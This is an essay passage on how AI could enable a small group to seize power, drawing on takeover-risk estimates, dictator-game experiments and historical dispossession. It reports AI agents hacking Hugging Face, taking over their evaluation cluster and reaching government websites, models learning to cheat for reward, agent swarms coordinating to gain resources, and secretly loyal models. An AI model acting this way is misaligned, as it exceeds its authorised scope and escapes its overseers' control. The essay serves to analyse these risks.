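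Competition limited this danger in 2026. Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. She considers this situation especially precarious if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes AI research much faster. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would be equivalent to a thirty-month lead at the earlier pace.

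Rapid technological change would also make resistance harder to organise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which a century of technological change takes place while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Judges, generals and legislators would then have about a tenth of the usual time to notice a plot and agree on a response. Even at the normal pace of events, the army in Tokyo in 1936 needed three days to put down a revolt that the emperor had already condemned.

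The three factors replace different people and leave different people able to refuse.

| Risk factor | Who could use it | Helpers it replaces | Who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to an institution's leader | Heads of state, commanders | Soldiers, police, civil servants | Officials and officers who approve and install it |
| Secret loyalty | Leaders of AI projects, officials, foreign states | Soldiers and staff, without their knowledge | Engineers or auditors who discover it |
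| Exclusive access | Company executives, senior officials | Planners, hackers, weapons designers | Colleagues with the same access |

### The people a plotter would still need

Dictators already have strong reasons to want this kind of help. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a companion essay to a *Foreign Affairs* article written with Bruce Schneier, describes a problem that autocrats have never solved. They need police officers, censors and generals, but a general able enough to win a war is also best placed to start a coup. So they have usually chosen loyal people over capable ones, and governed badly as a result. AI might help them watch their subordinates more closely, or do without them. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors aren't real people and that such anchors won't get arrested. They also won't protest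 on air, as the Russian journalist Marina Ovsyannikova did when she walked onto a live broadcast with an anti-war sign.

But AI needs staff too, at least for now. The essay's main objection is that a small group of engineers and data scientists has to keep the systems running, so the dictator still depends on people he can't fully trust. How much this protects everyone else depends on how small the group is. Suppose that a plot needs *n* people, that all of them must agree, and that each agrees with probability *r*, independently of the others. The plot gets its helpers with probability *rⁿ*. If *r* is 0.9:

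| Helpers needed | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 30 | 4% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 3 | 73% |

Real helpers don't decide independently, as Singh's officers show, and real plots can survive some refusals. Even so, refusals are a much greater threat to a plot that needs a hundred helpers than to one that needs three. A plotter can also choose three people far more carefully than he could choose an army, pay them well and watch them constantly.

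Each soldier added to a plot was another person who might object, but adding copies of one AI model mostly doesn't add chances of refusal, because the copies don't decide separately. If the model has a hidden loyalty, all the copies have it, and if training has made it refuse reliably, they all refuse. The plotter's prospects therefore come to depend on whoever trained the model.

The strongest human check on a seizure of power may come while people are still putting the machines in place. According to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, a Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 government databases and linked 8,700 officials to embezzlement or favouritism towards relatives. The officials it monitored pressured local governments, which began to roll it back in 2019. Soldiers and civil servants could resist their own replacements in the same way.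 This may be harder when a leader introduces the machines gradually and for good reasons. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that autonomous AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Such a plan can be an honest attempt to save money and still remove half of the people who might later refuse to help a leader seize power.

A small group might also take power without giving any order that people would want to refuse. Rose Hadshar, one of the three Forethought researchers, described such a case to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025. The United States still holds elections, but parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems that large technology companies run and have biased, so the candidates approve of what the companies do. Hardly anyone has a job, and voters pick whoever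 offers the best state handouts. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs settle foreign policy, investment and much of what people believe. Hadshar doubts that Americans would lose the vote, but in this scenario it no longer decides much. People have comfort without power, and soldiers willing to refuse orders could not prevent this, because nobody needs them to fire on a crowd.

### How likely a takeover by a few people is

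*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay that Forethought published in its newsletter in November, gives a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century, and that somebody has solved the alignment problem, in the sense that AI is obedient.

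Heads of government account for most of the risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders make up only about 8 per cent of the risk, mainly because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. That figure seems to exclude partnerships between a company and a head of government, in which the company would not face this obstacle. If so, company leaders could be among the 25 more than 8 per cent of the time.

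History gives some support to the reasoning about companies. In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column, Mukunda recalls that the British East India Company had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Its soldiers swore loyalty to the company, not to the Crown. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian uprising of 1857 and took over its army, but by then the company had plundered and governed much of India for over a century. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the House of Commons held its shares or took its money. A government that is able to stop a company may not try if too many of its members have ties to the company.

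The figures rest on very little evidence. They combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can help keep the author's opinions consistent, but it adds no evidence. No group of 25 has ever controlled the future, so the figures can't be checked against similar events. The author gives wide ranges and ends with the questions whose answers would most change the figures.

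The 23 per cent figure applies only if both conditions are met. If the chance of that were one half, takeovers of this sort would contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk, and if it were one fifth, 4.6 points. The figure is also an estimate of control, not of dispossession or killing, so it includes rulers who would treat everyone generously. The essay's ranking of the routes is more useful than the total. A head of government already commands soldiers and police and can give most orders lawfully, so he has fewer people to win over than a company executive does. An autocrat who overtakes the democracies may not need a coup at all, because his own soldiers already obey him and only foreigners would be left to resist.

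### Whether AI would refuse

If people can no longer stop a seizure of power by refusing to help, AI systems might stop it by refusing instead. Anthropic included this idea in the constitution it published for Claude in 2026, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The constitution says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help, as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is to consider how people are getting it, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models, more broadly rules out uses that would undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

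Copies of an AI that followed such principles would be a formidable obstacle, because they would all refuse together. But developers have to instil the principles through training, which is imprecise. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training language models on human feedback, argued in a 2026 lecture series that companies' training produces models that seek high scores and will increasingly cheat and lie to get them. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly. If developers can't dependably train models to stop cheating, they can't be sure of training them to refuse a coup either. Plotters are also unlikely to tell the models that they are planning a coup. They could divide the plan into tasks that each look like ordinary administration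 or security work.

Whoever controls the model could also retrain or replace it. Anthropic says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A chief executive who wanted a compliant version, or a government that could compel him to supply one, could therefore order a different model.

This became more than hypothetical in 2026, when Anthropic and the US defence department clashed over the company's refusal to let its models power fully autonomous weapons. Mukunda describes the two sides as being at war. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute a warning shot for how the risks of concentrated power will appear.

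People at Anthropic set the limit, not Claude. They acted like an officer declining an order, except that one decision by a handful of executives covered every copy of the model. This gives a supplier great power to obstruct a government that means to misuse AI. But an unelected supplier could also use that power to obstruct an elected government acting within the law. The limit didn't keep Anthropic out of military operations altogether, since Mukunda mentions reports that US forces used its systems in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A government can also turn to another supplier. OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million the year before. One company's refusal stops a government only if the other capable suppliers also refuse and the government can't build what it wants itself.

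Hadshar raised a related problem in her conversation with Qureshi. A well-meaning company might hide a loyalty in its models so it could switch them off if a government used them to seize power. Audits that search for secret loyalties would make a coup by the company harder but would also remove this check on the government. Government oversight of AI companies has the same drawback, because it strengthens the people who, by nonplus's estimates, are more likely to plot a coup.

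### Whether AI obeys at all

All of this assumes that AI does what its controllers intend, which it often didn't in 2026. Reuters reported in September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the scope the company had authorised.

Other failures happened outside the laboratory. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face and took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode went almost the way an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents had no ambition to take over fully and did not treat humans as obstacles. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents also reached websites of the SEC, which regulates American capital markets, and the Commerce Department.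 The company did not notice at the time, according to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026).

On this evidence, a would-be dictator in late 2026 could not have counted on a machine army, and the estimate of 23 per cent does not apply to AI this unreliable. The unreliability offers some protection, because plotters' lives depend on their helpers. An agent that goes beyond its instructions might expose the plot, start it too early or attack the wrong target.

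A model's misbehavior is a poor substitute for a soldier's refusal, though. The agents that hacked Hugging Face did harm that nobody had asked for, rather than declining a harmful task. A model can ignore the limits on a task and still carry it out, and a desperate or careless plotter might accept that. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from the public, but cancelling a release doesn't destroy a model. If companies hold back their most capable systems for misbehaving, the gap between what insiders and outsiders can use will grow, which is the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about.

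The protection would also disappear as developers made AI reliable, because reliable AI would obey a plotter too, unless developers had made it reliably refuse. They have good reason to make AI reliable, since they may otherwise lose control of it altogether. Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

Until then, a plotter who relied on AI would face a version of the problem that defeated the Soviet plotters in 1991. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary essay for a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describes how swarms of agents debated, put pressure on one another, chose leaders and coordinated to gain resources and internet access over the summer. The three writers are committed advocates and tell the story in its most alarming form. But if agents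 can coordinate in ways that their owners neither planned nor noticed, a plotter who sent them to seize a capital would have to guess, as generals have had to with their troops, what each would do once it saw what the others were doing.

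## Whether abundance weakens the motive to take everything

Even a group whose machines obeyed it perfectly would need a reason to use them against everyone else, and premise 3 of the argument is that the controlling group has reason to take everything. Optimists reply that people who already have all they could want gain nothing by robbing others, but whether that's true depends on what those people want.

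### Six motives

| Motive | Does abundance satisfy it? | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Yes, fairly soon | Neither taking nor killing, once satisfied |
| Status | No, because it depends on rank | Taking things that are scarce and prestigious |
| Security | Not while rivals remain | Disarming others, or killing them if disarming them seems too risky |
| Ideology | No | Control over how people live, and killing if it marks some of them as enemies |
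| Cruelty | No, and abundance makes it cheaper | Living victims, or killing if the aim is revenge |
| Open-ended projects | No | Taking, and killing only if people are in the way |

The desire to consume is the easiest motive to satisfy, because palaces and yachts would use little of an economy thousands of times larger than today's. The Astral Codex Ten essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that the world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy has about 400 billion stars, or more than 130 million stars per billionaire.

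However, if everyone becomes a thousand times richer, nobody's rank changes. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people might still compete for things nobody can make more of, such as land on Earth and objects from before the AI era, but that this probably wouldn't be a very harmful kind of inequality. Competition for land could still harm the people living on it. Killing people is a poor way to win status because it leaves fewer people to admire the killer, but that loss wouldn't matter to a ruler who cared only about his peers' opinion.

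Wealth doesn't make a group secure if its rivals are growing rich too. Until the group has defeated them or reached a settlement it trusts, it may attack people even if it has nothing against them and doesn't want their property.

A ruler with an ideology may mean well and still do great harm, for example by forcing gay people into conversion therapy or trying to breed a new kind of citizen. The pseudonymous writer cousin_it gave similar examples in a 2026 online debate with Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment.

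In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) worries about sadism and revenge. Davidson, one of the three Forethought researchers who studied AI-enabled coups, thinks people are more likely than AI systems to do evil for its own sake, and leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. A sadist with obedient machines could keep victims alive for a very long time, which might be worse for them than death.

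Someone with an open-ended project could want what everyone else has without disliking anyone, because no amount would be enough. He might want to fill as much of space as possible with happy people or with copies of himself, or to keep all of it empty and untouched.

### What the last 0.1 per cent is worth

Suppose the controlling group owns 1,000 units of wealth and keeping everyone else comfortable costs it one unit. Taking that unit back would increase the wealth it keeps for itself by about 0.1 per cent.

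Economists often assume that utility, a measure of how much someone values an outcome, rises with the logarithm of wealth. Each doubling then adds the same amount of utility, however rich the person already is. On this assumption the group gains

ln(1,000) − ln(999) ≈ 0.001.

Doubling the group's wealth would gain it 0.69, almost 700 times as much. If the group cared enough about everyone else to give up slightly more than 0.1 per cent of its wealth for them, it would leave the unit alone. A small risk of failure would also be enough to stop it. If a failed attempt would cost the group half its wealth, it shouldn't try to take the unit once the chance of failure reached about 0.15 per cent.

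An owner who values every unit equally gains the full 0.1 per cent. Risk would deter him almost as easily as the first owner, since he would be staking about 500 units to win one, and a 0.2 per cent chance of failure would make that a bad bet. The two owners differ much more in how they respond to growth. If their wealth rises to a million units while comfort for everyone else still costs one, the first owner gains only 0.000001 by taking that unit back, so a thousandth of the goodwill is enough to restrain him. The second still gains one unit, so he needs as much goodwill as before.

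Abundance therefore strongly restrains people who lose interest in further wealth, but it restrains those who keep wanting more only if they also care about others or fear failure. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, an online essay, argues that most people might be all right even under the most extreme dictatorship, because superintelligence could produce so much. That is plausible if the dictator loses interest in further wealth. If he doesn't, whether most people are all right depends on how much he cares about others.

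Even an owner who wants the whole galaxy would give up only one star in 400 billion by leaving the solar system alone. But at first, Earth's mines, farmland and power stations would be most of what he could reach, and people would be living on them. He might also want settlers. Astral Codex Ten argues that 3,000 plutocrats can't colonise a galaxy alone, so they might compete for ordinary people by offering them good conditions. Alternatively, they could fill it with their own descendants or with people engineered to their taste, and after a few thousand years everyone left on Earth would be a tiny fraction of the total population.

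cousin_it has a similar worry. A ruler with plenty to spare may be generous to his favourite creatures, but he could create new ones he liked better, or keep some of us and discard the rest. Cheap generosity protects people only if they are the ones the ruler wants to be generous to.

### When generosity becomes cheap

The cost would also be as low as 0.1 per cent only if the group were already extremely rich. An early version of an essay in *The Intelligence Curse* estimates that if American billionaires spent 1 per cent of their wealth on people abroad, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold, or double 16 times, before that 1 per cent could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. For the same gift to cost them only 0.1 per cent, their wealth would have to grow about 700,000-fold, or double between 19 and 20 times.

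| How fast wealth grows | Time until the gift costs 1% | Time until it costs 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every three months | 4 years | 5 years |
| Doubles every year | 16 years | 19 years |
| 30% a year | 42 years | 51 years |

At the start, American billionaires could not afford even a much smaller gift. Giving everyone $5,000 would cost about $40 trillion, roughly seven times everything they own on the essay's figures. After five years of growth at 30 per cent a year, it would still cost nearly twice what they owned. Governments could contribute too, and many people would still be earning a living. But if AI had already taken over most jobs and policing by then, the group would no longer need other people and would still find it expensive to support them. This is another reason to think the transition may be the most dangerous time.

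Sceptics might argue that the rich could already end extreme poverty and have chosen not to. 80,000 Hours notes that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, while the three richest men are worth over $1 trillion. Giving each of those people another dollar a day would cost about $290 billion a year, which would use up $1 trillion in three and a half years. Because the expense is so large, the men's failure to do this is little evidence of what they would do if it cost them a thousandth of their wealth. cousin_it thinks homelessness that rich societies could easily prevent is better evidence, and takes it as an upper limit on how good people are by nature.

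### Whether secure power makes people better

The debate between Herd and cousin_it is largely about what power does to the person who holds it. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, over some ten rounds of revision, before publishing. Both would prefer that nobody built such powerful AI, or that it followed human values instead of one person's orders. They disagree about what happens if the AI is obedient and only one or a few people control it.

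Writing about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd starts from the claim that the vast majority of people wish others well more than they wish them ill. He thinks past rulers behaved badly largely because they were in danger. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, so he had reason to be ruthless while he held it. Herd attributes much of the remaining harm to greed and bad information. For example, one Soviet regional chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production for years.

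A ruler with obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nobody to fear, no use for anyone's labour, and an adviser able to tell him the truth. Herd expects that such a ruler would probably become kinder over decades or centuries of safe reflection. He puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90–99 per cent and the chance of very bad ones at 1–10 per cent, though he says his uncertainty is large. He considers such rule dangerous but prefers it to giving everyone AI powerful enough to seize control, which he thinks is more dangerous.

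cousin_it reads history differently. In his view subjects have usually fared worse as their ruler's power over them became more absolute, and Leopold II was good to Belgians while he was brutalising the Congolese. He also doubts that the ruler would get honest advice, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and will now want a yes-man AI. Flattery could lead the ruler to think of other people as less important or less real.

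Herd answers that a ruler would have to ask a superintelligence to flatter him, and would remember having asked. But he accepts that leaders tend to avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this could lead them to ask for flattery. If AI is obedient, cousin_it has the stronger argument, because an obedient adviser is honest only as long as its owner wants honesty.

Other commenters raised several objections to Herd's optimism. One thought that comfort makes people complacent, since people tend to improve morally through hardship they wouldn't have chosen. A three-year-old who got everything he asked for would be unlikely to grow into a good adult, the commenter suggested, and a pampered ruler might not either. Herd replied that nobody's values need to improve. If the ruler cares even slightly more about people's happiness than about their suffering, he only has to tell his AI to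 make their lives better. This claim is more modest than the claim that secure power makes people better, and it is easier to believe, but it makes the outcome depend entirely on what the ruler was like to begin with.

That leads to the objection that ruthless people are more likely to win power. Herd agreed that viciousness often helps, but he pointed out that many people rise because others find them trustworthy. He thinks malevolent people make up less than 1 per cent of humanity, perhaps much less, and are overrepresented in powerful positions. His estimate of very bad outcomes is highly sensitive to how overrepresented they are. If they are 1 per cent of the population and each is *k* times as likely as anyone else to end up in control, the chance that the ruler is one of them is

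0.01*k* / (0.01*k* + 0.99).

With *k* at 10 this is about 9 per cent, near the top of Herd's range. It rises to 23 per cent with *k* at 30 and 50 per cent with *k* at 100. Nobody has measured *k* for people who try to take over the world. Davidson suspects that this selection could be very strong, and that whoever seized power for himself and a small group would probably be self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). But he adds that such people often behave badly because it gets them something, so a ruler with secure power and vast wealth might behave better than he did while gaining power.

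A commenter on *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* was not much reassured by this, arguing that a motive other than sadism doesn't excuse an atrocity, because ordinary evil consists in hurting people for a small profit or a little pleasure. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could outproduce everyone else. That reply addresses profit but not pleasure, and someone who harms others for trivial gains has shown that even a tiny benefit to himself outweighs his goodwill.

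Fear is harder to remove. One commenter observed that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might try to control opinion. Herd conceded that people might still compete for status, but thought a ruler could win approval most simply by giving people what they wanted.

Herd's argument offers much less reassurance if several rulers have their own AI, because they would have far more to fear from one another. He expects rivals to be more dangerous than a single ruler, since they may feel forced into drastic action. cousin_it argues that whatever a ruler spends on ordinary people makes him less competitive, so the winners will probably be those who care least about ordinary people. Competition can also absorb any amount of wealth, so abundance might never reach anyone outside the contest. Herd expects the contest to be fairly brief and thinks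 that even 1 per cent of a rapidly growing economy would give people more than they have ever had. But a war between two such rulers could kill most people before either had time to become kinder.

### Experiments on unchecked power

Economists have tested how thousands of people use complete power over a few dollars, though no experiment can test how someone would use secure power over the world. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide some money, and the other has to accept the decision. According to *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007), usually more than 60 per cent of the deciding players give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money.

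List tested whether this giving came from generosity or from being offered only chances to give. He recruited undergraduates at the University of Maryland and paired them anonymously, with partners in separate rooms. Each received $5, and the dictators received another $5. In the standard version, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5 or none of it. Other versions also let them take money from their partner, and in the last one both players first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

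| What dictators could do | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, all of it earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

When dictators could take everything their partner had, at least half of them took $4.50 or more. When the players had earned their money, 66 per cent neither gave nor took, and only 13 of the 47 took anything. The students were therefore less likely to take money a stranger had earned than money the stranger had simply been given. In a related experiment published in 2008, Nicholas Bardsley also found that people became less willing to give when they could take. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

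In the usual game, some people may give mainly because keeping everything would look selfish. Edward Lazear and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proportion who shared fell from 61 to 23 per cent when people could avoid the game for a small fee. A ruler can likewise avoid pressure to share by never meeting the people he has ruined.

Later experimenters kept the possible final outcomes the same but changed how much the dictator had to take to reach them. Partners tended to end up with more money when the dictator had to take more to be selfish, which suggests people feel worse about taking than about failing to give. If rulers are like this, they would hesitate more to seize a farm than to let its owner go hungry after he lost his income. Most of the new wealth in an automated economy would belong to the machines' owners from the start, so they could leave everyone else destitute without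 feeling they had taken anything.

Other games let players destroy one another's money. Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, found that most subjects did so even though it cost them some of their own, and that richer players lost more. In *The pleasure of being nasty* (2009), Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh let players destroy a partner's money without fear of retaliation. Players did so in almost 40 per cent of decisions, though they gained nothing by it. Spite is evidently more common than Herd's picture of human nature suggests, at least when it does little damage and nobody can trace it. Envy of the rich may explain part of the destruction, but it wouldn't give the rich a reason to attack the poor.

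The small stakes make all these results hard to apply. Five dollars is a tiny part of almost any student's lifetime wealth, and some students still took it, which is a reason not to assume that people ignore tiny gains. But the victim's loss was equally tiny, and the games didn't test whether the same students would take $5 from someone who would starve without it. They also didn't test how people change after years in power, or how they behave when they fear a rival. And undergraduates who sign up for an experiment are a poor sample of people who would try to seize a country. List warns against applying laboratory results to the outside world without a theory of how the two situations differ.

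### How the number of powerholders matters

If character varies as much as these experiments suggest, it matters how many characters share control. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explores this with a toy model of how humanity uses distant space after AI has transformed the economy. It includes three types of powerholder:

- Bodhisattvas, named after the compassionate figures of Buddhism, want to fill the universe with diverse, flourishing beings.
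- Rivals want just as much space for something incompatible with that, such as keeping it untouched.
- Easygoers care about the Milky Way but not much about anything beyond it.

The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, while the bodhisattvas and rivals buy distant ones cheaply. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, all equally rich, the future achieves a fraction *B* / (*R* + *B*) of its possible value. A small group of powerholders will probably include no bodhisattvas, in which case the future achieves almost none of its possible value. Adding people to the group raises the chance that it includes at least one.

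Forethought then adds destroyers. A single destroyer reduces the value to zero, for example by setting off a physical catastrophe that spreads through space. The table gives the average value if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, first with no destroyers and then with one destroyer per 100,000 people.

| Powerholders | Average value without destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
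|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | Almost 0% |

Even slight goodwill can also be enough to make powerholders share, if they act together. Suppose each values a unit spent on a shared good at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on himself. If all *N* powerholders agree to contribute one unit each, each gets shared benefits worth *Nm* to him, so the deal is worthwhile once *N* exceeds 1/*m*. If *m* were one thousandth, a thousand powerholders would just break even. Even powerholders who value each additional unit as much as the last therefore have a way to be generous, as long as they can trust one another to contribute.

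For these and similar reasons, Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and 1 million powerholders would be best for the long-term future, and concludes that it is especially important to prevent coups by very small groups. The figures rest on guesses about how common each type of person is, and the guesses for bodhisattvas range from one person in four to one in a million. The essay's author also thinks it rather unlikely that a single destroyer could ruin everything, and suspects that the best number is higher than estimated, partly because the model leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power.

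The model has a larger gap for people worried about surviving the next few decades, because it assumes the decency that premise 3 denies. Its easygoers already want a pleasant human society nearby. But the same reasoning applies to feeding and killing. Suppose that one powerholder in ten would pay to keep everyone else alive, and that one in a hundred would kill them. A single ruler would have a 10 per cent chance of being a rescuer and a 1 per cent chance of being a killer. Among 25 independent powerholders, there would be a 93 per cent chance of at least one rescuer and a 22 per cent chance of at least one killer. Sharing power is then much safer if the others can restrain a killer, but could be more dangerous if each can act alone. Twenty-five colleagues who had seized power together would also be far more alike than 25 strangers, so if one didn't care whether anyone else ate, the other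 24 might not care either.

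## Past cases in which people were killed or driven off their land

The past conduct of settlers, landlords and governments is better evidence of how a controlling group might behave than any laboratory game. They have had the chance to take everything a people owned, often when they wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it, while the students in List's experiment could take a stranger's five dollars.

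### When killing pays

*Strategic Mass Killings*, by Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015), models how a government may gain from killing civilians. Two groups share a country's income, which comes from work and natural resources. The group in power decides how much the other gets, knowing that the other may fight for more. Killing some of the other group's members leaves fewer people to share with and a weaker opponent, but it destroys what the dead would have produced. The economists predict that mass killing is most likely where income from natural resources is large, workers produce little, society is polarised, and institutions limit how unequally the groups can share the resource income.

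A much simpler calculation shows where most of these predictions come from. Let *R* be the resource income and *σ* the share of it that the weaker group receives. The group has *n* members, and each one's work is worth *b* to the rulers. If killing them all costs the rulers *C* in fighting and foreign penalties, it pays when

*σR* > *bn* + *C*.

Suppose that resource income, *R*, is 100, the group has 10 members and receives 30 per cent of that income, and *C* is 5. If each member's work is worth 4, killing the group saves the rulers 30 but costs them 45, which is the 40 of lost work plus *C*. If each member's work is worth only 1, the cost falls to 15 and the rulers gain from the killing. If *R* were 40 instead, they would save only 12, so they would leave the group alive even when each member's work is worth only 1.

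The least obvious prediction, about institutions, is that a rule guaranteeing a minority its share also gives the rulers something to gain by getting rid of the minority. Rwanda fits this fairly well. Its government agreed in August 1993 to share power with Tutsi rebels, and eight months later Hutu extremists who opposed the agreement began the genocide. Rwanda had little oil or mineral wealth, though, so it doesn't support the prediction about resources.

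Obedient AI would bring *b* close to zero and make *C* small, which both favour killing. It would also let the rulers stop paying people. If they can set *σ* at zero, killing gains them only the land and water that people still use. On this reasoning, people are in most danger when the rulers already have the means to kill them but must still honour their claims, such as a vote or a legal right to a dividend. Once the rulers no longer have to honour those claims, the greater danger is that they let people starve.

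Esteban and his colleagues tested their predictions by comparing countries and by comparing ethnic groups, and both comparisons linked oil, gas and diamonds to mass killing. The comparison of ethnic groups is useful because groups in the same country share a government, so the government's character can't by itself explain why one group suffers more than another.

The evidence on labour is harder to interpret. No dataset records what a ruler would lose if a particular group stopped working. Average income can serve as a proxy for productivity, but it also reflects schooling, honest administration and peace. Poor countries have more civil wars, and governments commit many of their massacres during wars. Mass killings are also rare, so a few cases can change the estimates substantially.

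*Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, 2006) used data from 1820 to 1998 and found that massacres were more likely at intermediate incomes than at low or high ones. A simple link between low productivity and killing doesn't explain this pattern. The poorest governments may have lacked the organisation to kill on a large scale, a limit that a government with obedient machines would not face. The study also found that massacres were less likely at very high levels of democracy, but the risk did not fall steadily as countries became more democratic, so a partial move towards democracy may not make a country safer.

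All these governments still needed somebody's work, so the data include no country where nobody's labour is worth anything, although the model can be extended to that case.

### Buying land and seizing it in America

Settlers in North America mostly wanted Native Americans' land, which they could either buy or fight for. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argue that the choice depended on the relative cost of the two. According to a summary of the article published by the International Center for Law & Economics, treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way of settling disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a newspaper account of the same research, according to which treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, but there were more battles than treaties over the next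 three decades.

The logic is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose that settlers and a tribe both value a valley at 100, and that the settlers would win a fight for it seven times in ten. Fighting would cost the settlers 20 and the tribe 10. The settlers then expect 70 − 20 = 50 from a fight, so they should prefer to buy the valley at any price below 50. The tribe expects 30 − 10 = 20, so it should prefer to sell at any price above 20. The gap of 30 between these prices is what the two sides would save by not fighting. They have a reason to trade as long as

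settlers' cost of fighting + tribe's cost of fighting > cost of negotiating.

The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains why negotiating became more expensive. Most eastern tribes farmed, and their neighbours recognised their boundaries, so a buyer knew whom to pay. On the Plains, tribes followed the bison and had trouble enforcing claims to particular land.

Meanwhile, fighting became cheaper for the settlers. At first they had to fight for land themselves or rely on a local militia, but a standing army moved the cost to taxpayers and soldiers. If the settlers' own cost in the example fell from 20 to 2, trading would save only 12, less than the 15 that negotiating cost, so the settlers would send for the army.

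The army also had its own reasons to fight, because wars brought promotions and justified its budget. General Sherman complained in 1866 that he did not see how to "make a decent excuse for an Indian war". Anderson went further in a later book. According to a review from the Independent Institute, he thought the best explanation for the rise in wars after the Civil War was that a standing army needed someone to fight.

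The timing may not fit this explanation, because accounts disagree about when the standing army began. The account in Reason dates it from the Mexican War of the 1840s, whereas The American Conservative dates it from after the Civil War. An army that grew in the 1860s can't have started a change that was under way by the 1840s, though it may have made it worse. Gold discoveries and railways were also drawing settlers west in these years. Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, so the number of treaties after that date is not evidence of how hard it was to negotiate.

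A machine army would reduce its owner's losses from fighting even further, because nobody on that side would die. But it would also remove one of the pressures that Anderson and McChesney describe, because obedient machines, unlike the officers they replace, have no careers to advance.

### How free the trades were

Counting treaties against battles makes the early decades look more peaceful than they were, because a tribe could lose its land without a battle. In the example, suppose an army raises the settlers' chance of winning to 95 per cent. The tribe then expects 5 − 10 = −5 from a fight, so it would do better to leave with nothing.

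The Cherokee lost their land after a small faction signed it away in an 1835 treaty without the authority of the Cherokee government. In 1838 the US Army forced the nation west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000 of some 16,000 people died. A study that counted treaties against battles would class the 1835 treaty as peaceful despite these deaths.

Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, examined what the US government paid in its treaties with tribes and concluded that it used its military superiority to lower the price. According to the passage that opens Kades (2000), *The dark side of efficiency*, Americans had dispossessed the Indians legally and "without shedding blood", which the Spaniards had failed to do with all their atrocities. American law held prices down by excluding other buyers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that private settlers could not buy land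 directly from tribes, so a tribe that wanted to sell could sell only to the government.

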